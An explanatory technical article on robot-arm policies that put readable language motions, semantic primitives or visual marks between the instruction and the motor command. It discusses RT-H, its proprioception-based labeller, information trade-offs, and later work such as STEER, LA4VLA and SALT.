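# Language motions and semantic primitives as readable intermediate actions in robot policies

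## What a language motion is and where it sits in a robot policy

A robot policy is a program that repeatedly computes a robot's next movement. Many recent policies for robot arms are neural networks that learn from demonstrations. People steer the arm through a task by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their movements from camera images and a written instruction. A *language motion* is a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", that describes the robot's next movement in words a bystander can understand. Some of these policies produce language motions as an intermediate step between the instruction and the motor command.

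Take a robot arm at a kitchen counter, in front of an open jar of pistachios. Three descriptions can apply to the same moment:

- the instruction, which stays the same for the whole task: "close the pistachio jar";
- the language motion, which may change at the next step: "rotate arm right";
- the motor command: 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217.

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) opens with this instruction and phrase. The paper describes the best-documented policy of this kind, which was built at Google DeepMind and Stanford. The numbers are a generic example that Google DeepMind (2023) published with an earlier model, RT-2, not a recording of a jar closing. RT-H encodes its commands the same way as RT-2.

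### What the arm receives

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) took a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images after training on web data, and trained it further to output robot actions. The paper called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which gave this family of models its name.

An action in RT-2 has eight parts. Three give the change in position of the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm), three give its change in rotation, one sets how far the gripper opens or closes, and one is a flag that ends the episode. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous part into 256 equal bins and outputs the number of the bin. If a position range ran from −10 to +10 centimetres, to take an invented figure, each bin would be a little under a millimetre wide. In the string above, the leading 1 is the flag, "128 91 241" is the change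 in position, "5 101 127" the change in rotation and 217 the gripper. (The example in the RT-2 paper itself stops at seven numbers, one short of its own format.)

The bins let a language model output actions as tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues started from two models. PaLI-X already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In PaLM-E, they overwrote the 256 least frequent tokens with bin numbers. One network with one set of weights could then answer a question about a photograph and move an arm. The two model types in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pooled robot data from many laboratories, used the same encoding of eight dimensions and 256 bins.

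Newer policies often output continuous values instead of binned ones. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a VLA called π0 that outputs continuous values in chunks of several future actions at a time. These commands are no easier to read than binned ones.

A person can learn very little from either format about what the arm is about to do. If every range in the example is symmetric about zero, 128 means almost no movement along the first axis, 91 means a moderate movement backwards along the second, and 241 means a large movement along the third. The reader still has to know which way the axes point and how wide a bin is, and then combine three rotations in their head. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three such strings a second, so a twenty-second attempt at the top rate produces 60 strings, or 480 numbers. The strings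 also don't refer to the scene, so the same numbers could bring the gripper down onto a lid or into the side of the jar.

### Two stages in place of one

RT-2 is a *flat policy*: it maps the image and the instruction straight to an action. RT-H puts a phrase in between. Its *phrase stage* predicts a language motion from the image and the instruction, and its *action stage* predicts the motor command from the image, the instruction and that phrase. Belkhale and colleagues write the combination as a product of two conditional probabilities:

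$$\pi(a, z \mid o, g) = \pi_h(z \mid o, g)\,\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z)$$

Here $o$ is the observation (the camera image), $g$ is the task description in ordinary language, $z$ is the language motion, and $a$ is the low-level action. The bar means "given". On the left, $\pi$ is the whole policy, which gives the probability of a phrase and an action together. On the right, $\pi_h$ (h for high-level) is the phrase stage and $\pi_l$ (l for low-level) is the action stage.

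RT-H uses the same network for both stages, a PaLI-X model with 55 billion parameters, and gives it a different question at each stage. The first question is what *skill* the robot should perform for the task. The second, which includes that skill, is what *action* the robot should perform. The phrase stage produces a distribution over phrases, and more than one can be reasonable. When Belkhale and colleagues listed the three most likely phrases for single images, they sometimes found phrases as different as "move arm left" and "close gripper", either of which could be a sensible next move.

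Both factors include $o$ and $g$ because the action stage cannot work from the phrase alone. "Move arm forward" does not specify the speed or exact direction. In one RT-H run with this phrase, the arm moved towards a napkin dispenser with a slight tilt for the grasp. In another, it made a shallow descent and turned the gripper, which kept the gripper clear of a cereal dispenser. With "rotate arm right", the arm stayed up on top of a closed jar in one scene and moved down to a lid on the table in another.

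Belkhale and colleagues also measured this variation across their validation data. For "move arm forward", the standard deviation of movement along the forward axis was 6.2, nearly as large as the mean of 7.7. Movement along the sideways and vertical axes also varied, though its average was small. A language motion therefore covers a broad range of movements, and the policy uses the image and the instruction to choose among them.

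Any joint distribution over phrases and actions can be factorised in this way, so the formula does not guarantee that the phrase influences the action. If the action stage learned to ignore $z$, then $\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z)$ would equal $\pi_l(a \mid o, g)$, and the system would be a flat policy that also outputs a phrase.

An experiment in *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that the worry is practical. The team trained a policy of about one billion parameters on short movements in a single direction, with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. The predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98 per cent of cases with a matching image, but in only 35 per cent with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, which is below the 50 per cent expected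 by chance. The result does not carry over directly to RT-H, because this policy had no phrase stage (the motion phrase arrived as its instruction) and its training always paired each phrase with a matching image. It does show that an image can override a plainly stated direction when a network receives both.

### Motions, primitives and subtasks

Researchers put phrases of quite different size between the instruction and the action, and a finding about one size need not hold for another.

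A language motion describes the robot's own movement and doesn't have to name an object. RT-H predicts a phrase for every time step. These phrases combine directions, rotations and gripper commands, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". The phrases used to train RT-H name no objects, although Belkhale and colleagues give "grasp the can" as an example in their introduction. They leave phrases such as "grasp the object handle" to future work.

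A *semantic primitive* is a unit of manipulation named for its physical effect. Lin and colleagues use grasp, place, lift, lower, transport, push, pull, press, move, rotate and a few more. They assign each segment of a demonstration to the category that matches its "dominant physical effect", judging by the state of the gripper, the state of the object and any contact, as well as the movement. The same upward movement of an arm therefore counts as lifting if the gripper holds a cup, but as moving if the gripper is empty. Segments are longer than a single step, averaging 46 video frames.

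A *subtask* is larger still and names a goal or an object, such as "pick up the soup". In Hi Robot, for example, a user can ask for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, and a vision-language model turns the request into a series of commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", each generally covering one to three seconds of movement. That model runs again once a second, or immediately if the user interrupts. A second model, π0, receives the current command, the camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs the movement.

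Unlike RT-H's action stage, the low-level model in Hi Robot does not receive the user's original request. The request reaches it only through the command, so if the command leaves out the tomatoes, the low-level model has no other source for that detail. RT-H's action stage can still use the instruction when the phrase is poor, which should make it less sensitive to a bad phrase but also makes it easier for the network to ignore a good one.

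Training data can also mix the levels. Shi and colleagues added small movements such as "move the right arm to the left" to Hi Robot's training data, alongside the subtasks. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) trains one policy on several styles of command. One style is "atomic motions", which don't refer to anything in the scene, while others can identify an object by its pixel coordinates in the image.

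Subtasks are much more common than language motions. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) listed 17 systems that use language between instruction and action. Fifteen used what the survey calls language plans, which are roughly subtasks. The other two, RT-H and NaVILA, used language motions. NaVILA is a navigation system with commands like "move forward 75 cm". Zhong, Bai and colleagues judged language motions not expressive enough to become mainstream, since words are ambiguous and describe dexterous manipulation badly.

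That July 2025 forecast looks partly right so far. Phrases for single movements have returned in 2026, but often in a different role. *LAP* (2026) expresses low-level actions in natural language and trains the model to output those words during pretraining. Lin and colleagues use motion phrases as input in a training phase without images. Neither approach has the policy predict a phrase at each step and then act on it. The steerable policies come closer to this, because a separate high-level model can choose the motion phrase for them.

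### Work before RT-H

Robots could respond to small verbal commands long before VLAs, but engineers fixed the meaning of each command in advance. Belkhale and colleagues cite two earlier approaches. In one, a language model breaks a task into a sequence of hard-coded motion primitives. Their example is a 2022 paper by Sharma, Torralba and Andreas. In the other, designers define a fixed set of corrections and map whatever the user says to the nearest one, as Broad and colleagues did in 2017 for assistive robot arms.

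RT-H also tried hard-coding a movement for each phrase, but found this impractical. For many phrases, no single predefined movement could make progress on the task both safely and efficiently, as one would expect given how much the movements described by "move arm forward" vary.

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) is a close predecessor of this two-stage structure. Its agent has a thought generator, which outputs a sentence at each step, and an action generator, which receives the sentence, the mission and the observations so far. Apart from the added history, this is the factorisation above with a "thought" in place of $z$. Hu and Clune also argue that readable thoughts help with safety, because a person who can read them can diagnose a failure, steer the agent with a different thought, or stop it before it does harm. Later work repeats this argument.

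Their agent, however, moved through a simulated two-dimensional grid of rooms with actions such as left, forward and pickup. Its thoughts described goals, for example "open red door to explore". Hu and Clune produced them by translating the internal states of a hand-written solver, so in the training data, apart from some noise they added on purpose, each thought reflected the plan behind the action. A language motion such as "move arm forward" describes what the arm is about to do but not why, and in RT-H a program derives the phrase from the recorded movement. In 2024, RT-H introduced these lower-level phrases on a physical arm, with meanings that the network learns from context.

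### Four properties to judge

Whether the extra stage is worth having depends on four properties. *Readability* is how well a person can tell from the phrase what movement to expect. *Faithfulness* is how well the phrase reflects what actually determines the action. *Correctability* is how much a person or another model can improve the robot's behaviour by supplying a different phrase. *Precision* is how closely the resulting movement meets the position, angle and timing the task requires.

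A language motion such as "rotate arm right" can be readable without determining the action, because the action stage may take its direction from the image. A policy may also follow a correction exactly and still fail the task by setting the lid down a centimetre to one side of the jar.

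## Labelling demonstrations with motion phrases

A phrase stage learns from examples, so every time step in its training data needs a phrase. Robot demonstrations come with only one instruction for the whole episode, so these phrases have to be added. RT-H's training set had 100,000 demonstrations to label this way.

Belkhale and colleagues found that people did this labelling poorly. Their wording varied across the dataset, and some of their labels were wrong. They often marked the switch from one movement to the next at the wrong moment, and they misjudged directions because of the camera angle. For example, a camera that faces the robot shows the robot's left on the right of the picture. The team also tried GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, but couldn't get reasonable phrases from it. They suspected that such models were too weak at relating words like "left" and "forward"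 to a robot's surroundings.

### RT-H's labeller, step by step

The labeller they built instead is a short program that never looks at an image. It works from proprioception, the robot's own record of its position and movement, and handles each time step as follows:

1. It ties each dimension of the movement to a pair of direction words. A positive change along the vertical axis means "up", for example, and a negative one "down". There are nine dimensions: three for the arm's position, three for its rotation, two for the robot's mobile base and one for the gripper.
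2. It drops every dimension in which the change is below a "small action" threshold.
3. It puts the remaining dimensions in order of magnitude, largest first.
4. It joins their direction words into a phrase.

If the arm is mainly moving forward but has also begun to close its gripper, the phrase is "move arm forward and close gripper". A few direction words combine this way into more than 2,500 phrases, with no human labels. Most are rare, and Belkhale and colleagues put the number in active use at roughly 256. They used the same procedure for every task and dataset, so a developer has to design it only once. Because the program computes the phrase from the action, the phrase always carries some information about the action.

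The RT-H paper gives no value for the threshold. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings of a similar labeller. It compares the robot's current state with its state four steps later and keeps each axis on which the difference exceeds 0.03. If no axis qualifies, the label is "stop". The scheme allows 729 labels, but only 54 of them each cover more than 0.1 per cent of cases. "Stop" alone accounts for 26.9 per cent, and the five most common labels for 58 per cent. On this data, a phrase stage that always output "stop" would be right about a quarter of the time, so raw phrase accuracy can make a model look better than it is.

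### One movement, two phrases

The threshold has a large effect on the label. Suppose that in one labelling window the arm moves 4 cm forward, 1.2 cm left and 0.3 cm up, turns 6 degrees clockwise, and closes its gripper by 5 per cent of the full range. To make these changes comparable, the labeller divides each by a large movement of the same kind, here 5 cm, 30 degrees and the full gripper range.

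| Movement | Recorded change | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 cm | 5 cm | 0.80 |
| Left | 1.2 cm | 5 cm | 0.24 |
| Clockwise | 6° | 30° | 0.20 |
| Up | 0.3 cm | 5 cm | 0.06 |
| Close gripper | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the phrase is "move arm forward and left and rotate arm clockwise". With a threshold of 0.3, it is "move arm forward". Both are accurate, but the longer phrase includes a rotation that may matter for the grasp, while the shorter one is easier to read and predict. The level of detail in the phrases is a separate design choice.

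The division matters as much as the threshold, because without it the labeller would compare metres with radians, and the phrase for the same movement would depend on the units. With distances in metres, the forward movement would count as 0.040 and the turn as 0.105, so the phrase would start with the turn, and a threshold of 0.06 would reduce it to "rotate arm clockwise". If the robot recorded centimetres, the forward movement would count as 4.0, and a threshold of 0.2 would give "move arm forward and left and up", with no turn.

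RT-H's own figures show that its labeller can't have compared raw numbers either. Belkhale and colleagues report the mean and spread of the movement for each basic phrase, and note that positions and rotations are not on a common scale. For "move arm forward", the typical size (the root mean square, which ignores sign) works out to 9.9 along the forward axis and 11.4 around one of the rotation axes. If the labeller had ranked the raw numbers, the forward movement would have been the largest in every step with this label, so its typical size could not have been smaller than the rotation's. The labeller must therefore have rescaled the dimensions or used separate thresholds, but the paper doesn't specify which.

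*CycleVLA* (2026) takes the second route. It applies Zawalski and colleagues' labels to demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, but sets separate thresholds for translation, rotation and the gripper. It also rescales the gripper reading to between 0 and 1, and tries 50 translation thresholds within 0.01 of a starting value. A single threshold of 0.03 is harder to justify because, if positions are in metres and angles in radians, it equals 3 cm of movement but only 1.7 degrees of rotation.

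### Labelling whole segments

Other labellers cut a demonstration into longer pieces and name the object involved. *STEER* (Smith, Irpan and colleagues, 2024) also starts from proprioception, but it detects events. To label a grasp, it finds the moment when the gripper goes from fully open to fully closed and uses the wrist's orientation to calculate which way the gripper was pointing. It then matches that direction to the closest of a set of reference directions, which people have labelled as top-down, side or diagonal. It labels the demonstration up to that moment with a phrase such as "grasp pink cup from the side", copying the object's name from the original instruction.

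If the wrist later switches from one of these orientations to another while the gripper stays closed, the program labels that part of the demonstration as reorienting the object. It has similar rules for lifting and placing. People had to inspect only about 20 clusters of grasps, and the program could then label all 70,000 demonstrations in the main dataset.

Smith and colleagues trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, one with the original instructions and one with the new phrases as labels. When asked to pick up a Coke can from the top or from the side, only the second policy changed its grasp.

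STEER also tested pouring, which none of the demonstrations showed, with a person choosing the commands. The robot succeeded in nine of ten attempts with STEER's phrases and in seven of ten with motions in the style of RT-H. A gap of two attempts means little, but the RT-H-style motions took much more effort. They required about 15 commands on average, and the person had to watch the arm and react, whereas STEER needed five commands, which could run without such close guidance. When a vision-language model chose the commands instead of a person, STEER succeeded in six of ten attempts.

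Chen, Bhatia and colleagues built a much larger pipeline for *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. It first extracts motion phrases with the method of Zawalski and colleagues. Other models find the relevant objects, track them through the video and locate the gripper in each image. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, then receives the task instruction, the list of objects and the sequence of motion phrases with consecutive repeats removed, and groups the time steps into subtasks. A second query turns each subtask into a set of commands, some with directions and some with pixel positions. This expanded 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. In training, each frame is paired with one command chosen at random from those that fit it.

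The pipeline thus uses the motion phrases both to build commands and to find where one subtask ends and the next begins. If a movement is too small to pass the threshold, Gemini can't take it into account when placing a boundary. Object positions can also be wrong. The prompt for the second query includes a warning that the detector may have picked the wrong instance of an object, but Gemini has to work out when this has happened.

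### Primitives with a human check

Lin and colleagues had a vision-language model propose labels for 9,560 demonstrations from DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation data, and then had people check the labels. A program first marked the moments when the arm was nearly still and when the gripper opened or closed. The model, Qwen-3-VL-Plus, received these times as hints, along with two video frames per second, the task instruction and a fixed vocabulary of primitives. It returned segments, each with a start time, an end time, a primitive and a short instruction.

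| | Object manipulation | Contact interaction | Free-space motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | grasp, place | | |
| Translation | lift, lower, transport | push, pull, press | move |
| Rotation | wrist rotate, reorient | | rotate, reorient |

Each segment gets only one primitive, even when movements overlap. If the arm carries an object sideways and tilts it a little on the way, the primitive is "transport". The instruction can still include the smaller movement, as in "transport the object left while keeping it upright". RT-H would add the tilt to its phrase or leave it out, depending on the threshold.

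Human annotators scored the proposed segments from 0 to 3, and the team kept the 33,116 of 56,899 that scored at least 2. Problems included clips cut too finely, two primitives merged into one, misplaced boundaries, and instructions that didn't match the movement. A tenth of the segments were each scored by at least two annotators, whose agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Vision-language models had clearly improved since Belkhale and colleagues tried GPT-4V, but over 40 per cent of the proposals were still unfit for training.

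Lin and colleagues then used the segments to pretrain three versions of a policy. The first used only the instructions, the robot's state and the actions. The second also used the camera images, and the third used a mix of both formats. The researchers then trained all three, and a version with no pretraining, on the test tasks with images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) | Real arm |
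|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

On the real arm, pretraining without images led to 49 successes in 60 attempts (20 on each of three tasks), against 29 with images. That gap is too large to put down to chance. But the tasks suited the method, because only the instruction identified the target. The starting scene was the same whichever button, shelf position or grid cell the robot had to aim for. When the team added noise to the camera images in two of the tasks, pretraining without images still had the higher success rate (67.5 per cent against 42.5).

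After pretraining without images, and before any training on the test tasks, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 99 per cent of cases. This fell only to 95 per cent when the team replaced the robot state with one from an opposite movement. The policy received no image in either test, so the results don't show that it would follow the instruction if an image contradicted it.

It's also hard to say how much of the gain comes from good labels. The versions with and without images used the same labels, so comparing them measures the effect of removing the images. Lin and colleagues didn't pretrain a version on the unchecked segments or the original task instructions, which would have isolated the effect of the labelling.

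### How labels go wrong

The most obvious fault of a threshold is flicker. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is 0.25. The leftward movement, at 0.24, is omitted from the phrase, but a slight wobble of the operator's hand can raise it to 0.26 at the next step and then lower it again. The label then alternates between "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left", a distinction the phrase stage has to learn from images that hardly change. RT-H's ordering rule can add to the problem, because "forward and left" may alternate with "left and forward" when the two movements are nearly equal. Zawalski and colleagues avoid these reversals by using a fixed word order.

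A developer can detect flicker by counting the phrases that last only one or two steps. Measuring movement over several steps reduces flicker but makes the timing of transitions less precise. With a window of four steps, the label "close gripper" can appear up to four steps before the gripper moves.

Thresholds can also cause slow movements to be labelled "stop". If 0.03 stands for 3 cm, an arm that takes four steps to cover the last 2 cm to a lid gets that label. Some of the 26.9 per cent of "stop" labels may be careful approaches like this, which often need the most precision. A developer can look for them by checking how far the arm travels during consecutive "stop" labels.

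In a related fault, the RT-H robot occasionally closed its gripper and then got stuck because the phrase stage kept predicting the same phrase. Belkhale and colleagues think the likely cause is that the images barely change between closing the gripper and the next movement. They suggest adjusting the labeller as one remedy.

Mixed reference frames cause more harm. "Left" can mean the robot's left, the camera's left or the gripper's left. Lin and colleagues define all directions from the robot's base, but a person labelling from video can easily use the camera's frame instead. If a dataset mixes the two, the same phrase can describe opposite movements, and the network has to infer from the background which convention applies.

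The fault shows up in the average movement for each phrase, computed separately for each robot, camera and source of labels. RT-H's published averages look right because, for all 14 basic phrases, the named axis has the largest mean, and opposite phrases have opposite signs. Labels that a program generates from one robot's own records should pass this check almost automatically. The check is more useful when a team pools datasets or adds labels written by people or vision-language models.

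Motion phrases can omit secondary movements even when the labeller works as intended. In the invented example, neither phrase mentions the 3 mm rise, which might be what gets the gripper over the rim of a bowl. In RT-H's data, the steps labelled "move arm left" also include, on average, some rotation around two axes, which Belkhale and colleagues attribute to the tasks in the dataset. A wide spread of values on the axes a phrase leaves out suggests that it is omitting such movements. The action stage may recover the missing movement from the image, but a person reading the phrase won't know to expect it.

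### What the arm did, and why

The labeller computes each phrase from recorded motion, so the phrase doesn't include the reason for the movement. "Move arm left" is correct when an operator brings an oatmeal packet over a bowl or steers around a cereal dispenser. It is also correct when the operator's hand slips left, and the policy then learns to predict that phrase and repeat the slip.

A label that names an object includes a guess about the motion's purpose. STEER takes the object from the instruction, so if an operator briefly grasped the wrong cup, the label would still name the right one. Chen and colleagues go further by giving Gemini an image, the subtask the robot went on to perform and the motions it made, and asking for a rationale that would lead to this behaviour. The rationale may well be sensible, but Gemini infers it from the outcome, without a record of what the operator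 was thinking.

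## Choosing how fine the phrases are and whether to use words

The designer of a labeller also decides how much detail the phrases contain. Finer phrases give the action stage more guidance but are harder for the phrase stage to predict, which Belkhale and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off. If an arm is moving slowly towards a jar, "move arm" is correct and easy to predict, but it gives the action stage almost no help. "Move arm forward" adds the direction. "Move arm forward slowly" also adds the speed, but the phrase stage then has to predict the right speed from the image, and a wrong prediction can mislead the action stage.

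### How the two stages share the difficulty

If the labeller computes each phrase from the action itself, as RT-H's does, the trade-off follows from an identity in information theory:

$$H(a \mid o, g) = H(z \mid o, g) + H(a \mid o, g, z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). As before, $o$ is the image, $g$ the instruction, $z$ the phrase and $a$ the action. The left side is the uncertainty about the action, given the image and the instruction. The first term on the right is the uncertainty the phrase stage must resolve, and the second is what remains for the action stage.

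In an invented example, a robot arm can move in four directions at four speeds, and all 16 combinations are equally likely to be its next movement. "Slowly" covers the two lower speeds.

| Phrase | Left to the phrase stage | Left to the action stage |
|---|---|---|
| "move arm" | 0 bits | 4 bits |
| "move arm forward" | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| "move arm forward slowly" | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Every row adds up to four bits, so finer phrases only shift uncertainty from one stage to the other. Any benefit must come from how well a network learns the two parts from limited data. Belkhale and colleagues point to sharing data between tasks. Pouring from a cup and picking up a can have different instructions but need the same motions until the gripper holds the object, so demonstrations of one can help with the other. Very fine phrases reduce this advantage because each phrase has fewer examples.

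RT-H's validation data give a rough idea of how much error comes from each stage. RT-H reports the mean squared error of the predicted actions with the model's own phrase and with the labeller's phrase. Using the labeller's phrase reduced the error from 24.9 to 17.9 on the simpler kitchen tasks and from 23.6 to 17.8 on the more varied tasks, about a quarter in both cases.

That quarter probably overstates how much a better phrase stage could help. The labelled phrase shows which of several sensible moves the operator happened to make, and predicting any other move counts as an error even if it would have worked.

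Belkhale and colleagues conclude that their phrases strike a good balance. RT-H reached very high success rates even on the most precise tasks when a person corrected its phrases during the run, so the phrases must be fine enough for those tasks if someone chooses them well. But the team didn't compare coarser or finer wordings, and left the question of the best level of detail to future work.

Some phrases in a vocabulary can also be finer than others. In RT-H's data, the arm moves little during steps labelled "close gripper", with a standard deviation of 2.0 or less along each position axis, so the phrase nearly determines what the arm will do. "Move arm backward" leaves much more open, with a standard deviation of 10.1 along the forward-backward axis and more than 9 around each rotation axis.

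### Replacing the phrases with numbers

In 2024, Belkhale and colleagues tested whether the intermediate labels need to be words by training two variants of RT-H that kept both stages but used integers instead of phrases. Each variant attempted eight tasks ten times each.

The first variant, RT-H-OneHot, replaced each distinct phrase with a number, starting with the most common. For example, "move arm forward" might become 0 and "move arm forward and left" might become 14. The labeller grouped the actions as it did for RT-H, but this variant did much worse.

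The other variant, RT-H-Cluster, dropped the labeller. The team rescaled the actions and used K-means to sort them into 256 clusters of similar actions, to match the number of phrases in active use. This variant did slightly worse than RT-H on average, but better on opening and closing the pistachio jar, the two hardest tasks.

| How actions are grouped | Labels are words | Labels are integers |
|---|---|---|
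| By the labeller's rules | RT-H | RT-H-OneHot: much worse |
| By K-means | not tested | RT-H-Cluster: slightly worse on average, better on the jar |

The top row isolates the effect of wording, because both versions divide the actions identically. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of language. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so a network can apply what it learns about one to the other, whereas numbers such as 0 and 14 don't indicate that two motions are related.

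Another possible reason is that the underlying model had already learned something about "forward" and "left" from its web training. The experiment can't separate the effect of this prior knowledge from the benefit of shared words. Using the same invented word each time for a given direction would keep the sharing and remove the prior knowledge.

RT-H-Cluster's results are harder to interpret because it differs from RT-H in both the grouping and the labels. Belkhale and colleagues suggest that the clusters contain finer information about the action, which helps with precise tasks, but are harder for a phrase stage to predict across a broad dataset without language. This hypothesis fits the trade-off, but to test it the team would need to measure how often the phrase stage picks the right cluster and how large the action error is when it does. They published the second measurement for RT-H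 but not for the clusters. The advantage on the jar tasks also rests on only ten attempts per task.

In the right-hand column, the clusters did much better than the numbered phrases even though both variants use integers, so the grouping must matter as well as the wording. The number of labels may explain part of this gap. RT-H-OneHot has far more than 256 labels, most of them rare, and a network is unlikely to learn what a rare number means. Rare phrases are easier to learn because their words also occur in common phrases. Restricting RT-H-OneHot to the 256 most common phrases would show how much of its deficit comes from rare labels.

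Either variant removes the method's main attraction for a person watching the robot, who cannot tell from "143" what the arm will do next or correct it without a lookup table. A developer could run the labeller on the centre of each cluster and display the resulting phrase, but several clusters might then appear as "move arm forward", hiding the extra detail that may have made them useful.

### Letting a person choose the level

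*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) directly compares command styles. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations with a small WidowX robot arm. The policy could accept commands in the form of whole tasks, subtasks, atomic motions (the equivalent of language motions), points in the image, traces for the gripper to follow, and combinations of these.

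A person then replaced the phrase stage. They watched the robot and could interrupt it to type a new command. To refer to a location, they put a marker in the text and clicked on the camera image, and the interface filled in the pixel coordinates. They had to wait at least two seconds between commands, which imitated a system where a slower model issues the commands and kept the person from effectively driving the arm by remote control.

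The tasks fell into four groups: those similar to the training data, those that needed unusual movements (such as placing an object high up), those that depended on spatial relations (such as "the pot on the left"), and those with objects whose names never occurred in the training data. The experiment ran with one style at a time, then with all styles allowed.

The person succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time when free to choose the style. Each style used alone did worse than that but better than giving the robot only the task instruction. Atomic motions were the best single style overall and did best on tasks with spatial relations. Points and traces did best on unfamiliar objects, because they can direct the gripper to an object that the policy can't recognise by name. Tasks and subtasks didn't come first in any group, but they were especially reliable for familiar steps such as reaching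 for a known object.

"Move left" did well even though it is vague and the person could replace it only every two seconds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the policy filling in the missing detail. With an empty gripper, the policy tended to move left and down towards something it could grasp. If it already held an object, it might move left and up towards a container. When told to open the gripper near a container, it sometimes moved above the container first. The policy reproduces these combinations because the demonstrations contain them.

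The same behavior can cause mistakes. If a carrot and a cube are both to the right, "move right" could send the arm to either one. Like the low-level model in Hi Robot, this policy receives only the current command, so its input doesn't indicate which object the person means.

The experiment provides little evidence about how well a model would choose the commands. A person chose them in place of the phrase stage, so the experiment tested only the action stage's half of the trade-off. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 choose the commands but didn't let it use gripper traces, because it was bad at producing them. Traces drawn by a person had been among the best styles for unfamiliar objects, but points, which Gemini could supply with the help of a second query, were more practical.

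The runs with Gemini also show how a phrase can fail when it names an object. When Gemini could only give subtasks, it told the robot to "grasp the screw", and the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini had it release the corn and repeated the command, but the robot picked up the corn again. On the next two attempts, it picked up a mushroom. Gemini identified the problem each time but couldn't use a subtask to direct the robot "further to the left". The team thinks a motion command would probably have worked.

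### Codes that keep verbs apart

RT-H's phrases are separate from its motor commands, but another approach builds the distinctions of language into the commands themselves. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) studied action tokenizers, which compress a short stretch of movement into a few codes for a VLA to predict. Designers usually train a tokenizer to reproduce the original movement as accurately as possible, so two numerically close movements may share a code even if people would describe them with different verbs.

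Li and colleagues first measured how much a movement reveals about the verb in its instruction. Using 27,271 episodes from BridgeData V2 with 17 verbs, they trained classifiers to predict the verb from the movement, from the first and last images, or from both. Adding the movement to the images added 0.059 bits of information about the verb, while adding the images to the movement added 0.282 bits. Most of what distinguishes the verbs is therefore visible in the result, such as a folded cloth. The movement contributes most for verbs like "move" and "put", whose results can look alike.

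Their tokenizer, SALT, converts eight time steps of movement into seven codes, each from its own list of 256. A decoder turns the codes back into movement. During training, the codes for a whole episode also go to a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the tokenizer receives a penalty if that model can't reproduce the episode's instruction from them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

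The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second keeps the encoder's output close to the available codes, and the third, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises losing the instruction. The language model is needed only while the tokenizer is being trained. The VLA then learns to predict the codes as it would with any other tokenizer.

On four simulated tasks, a small VLA succeeded in 69 of 96 attempts (71.9 per cent) with SALT, 41 (42.7 per cent) with the same tokenizer without the instruction penalty, and 30 (31.2 per cent) with FAST, a widely used tokenizer that compresses movements by frequency. SALT had a higher success rate than the version without the penalty even though it reproduced the movements slightly less accurately (an error of 0.088 against 0.080).

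The reason for the gain is unclear. All four tasks were pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a spoon on a towel or one block on another. They hardly test whether a policy can tell "flip" from "turn", so the benefit may come from some other property of the codes. Li and colleagues say they haven't established that the better-organised codes caused the higher success rate. They also list the small model, single dataset and lack of real-robot tests as limitations.

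Some codes match verbs closely. For one code, 98 per cent of the movements that used it came from episodes with "flip" in the instruction. Another code covered both "turn" and the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same action without the word. The codes are still weak on rare verbs. On a score that gives all 17 verbs equal weight, a classifier reached 39.1 with SALT's codes, 37.3 with the plain tokenizer's and 53.0 with the original movement.

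A developer could use these associations to build a dictionary of codes, which would be easier to interpret than one for K-means clusters. It would still be a poor substitute for a phrase, because "flip" doesn't specify which way the arm will move, many codes don't belong to any one verb, and each stretch of movement uses seven codes at once. One advantage of codes is that the decoder computes the movement from them, whereas an action stage can produce a movement that doesn't follow the phrase. But the verb attached to a code is only a statistical association and can be wrong for a particular movement.

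### Marks on the camera image

Exact locations are especially hard to describe in words. *Action with Visual Primitives* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses marks on the camera image, such as points and boxes. These visual primitives are unrelated to semantic primitives such as grasp and push. The paper's policy, AVP, predicts a mark showing where the gripper should act next, converts it into the same internal format as the image, and passes both to a second network that computes the movement.

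As with RT-H, the training labels come from the robot's own records, so nobody has to draw boxes by hand. A program finds the moments when the gripper opens or closes, takes its 3D position at those moments, and calculates where that position appears in each camera image.

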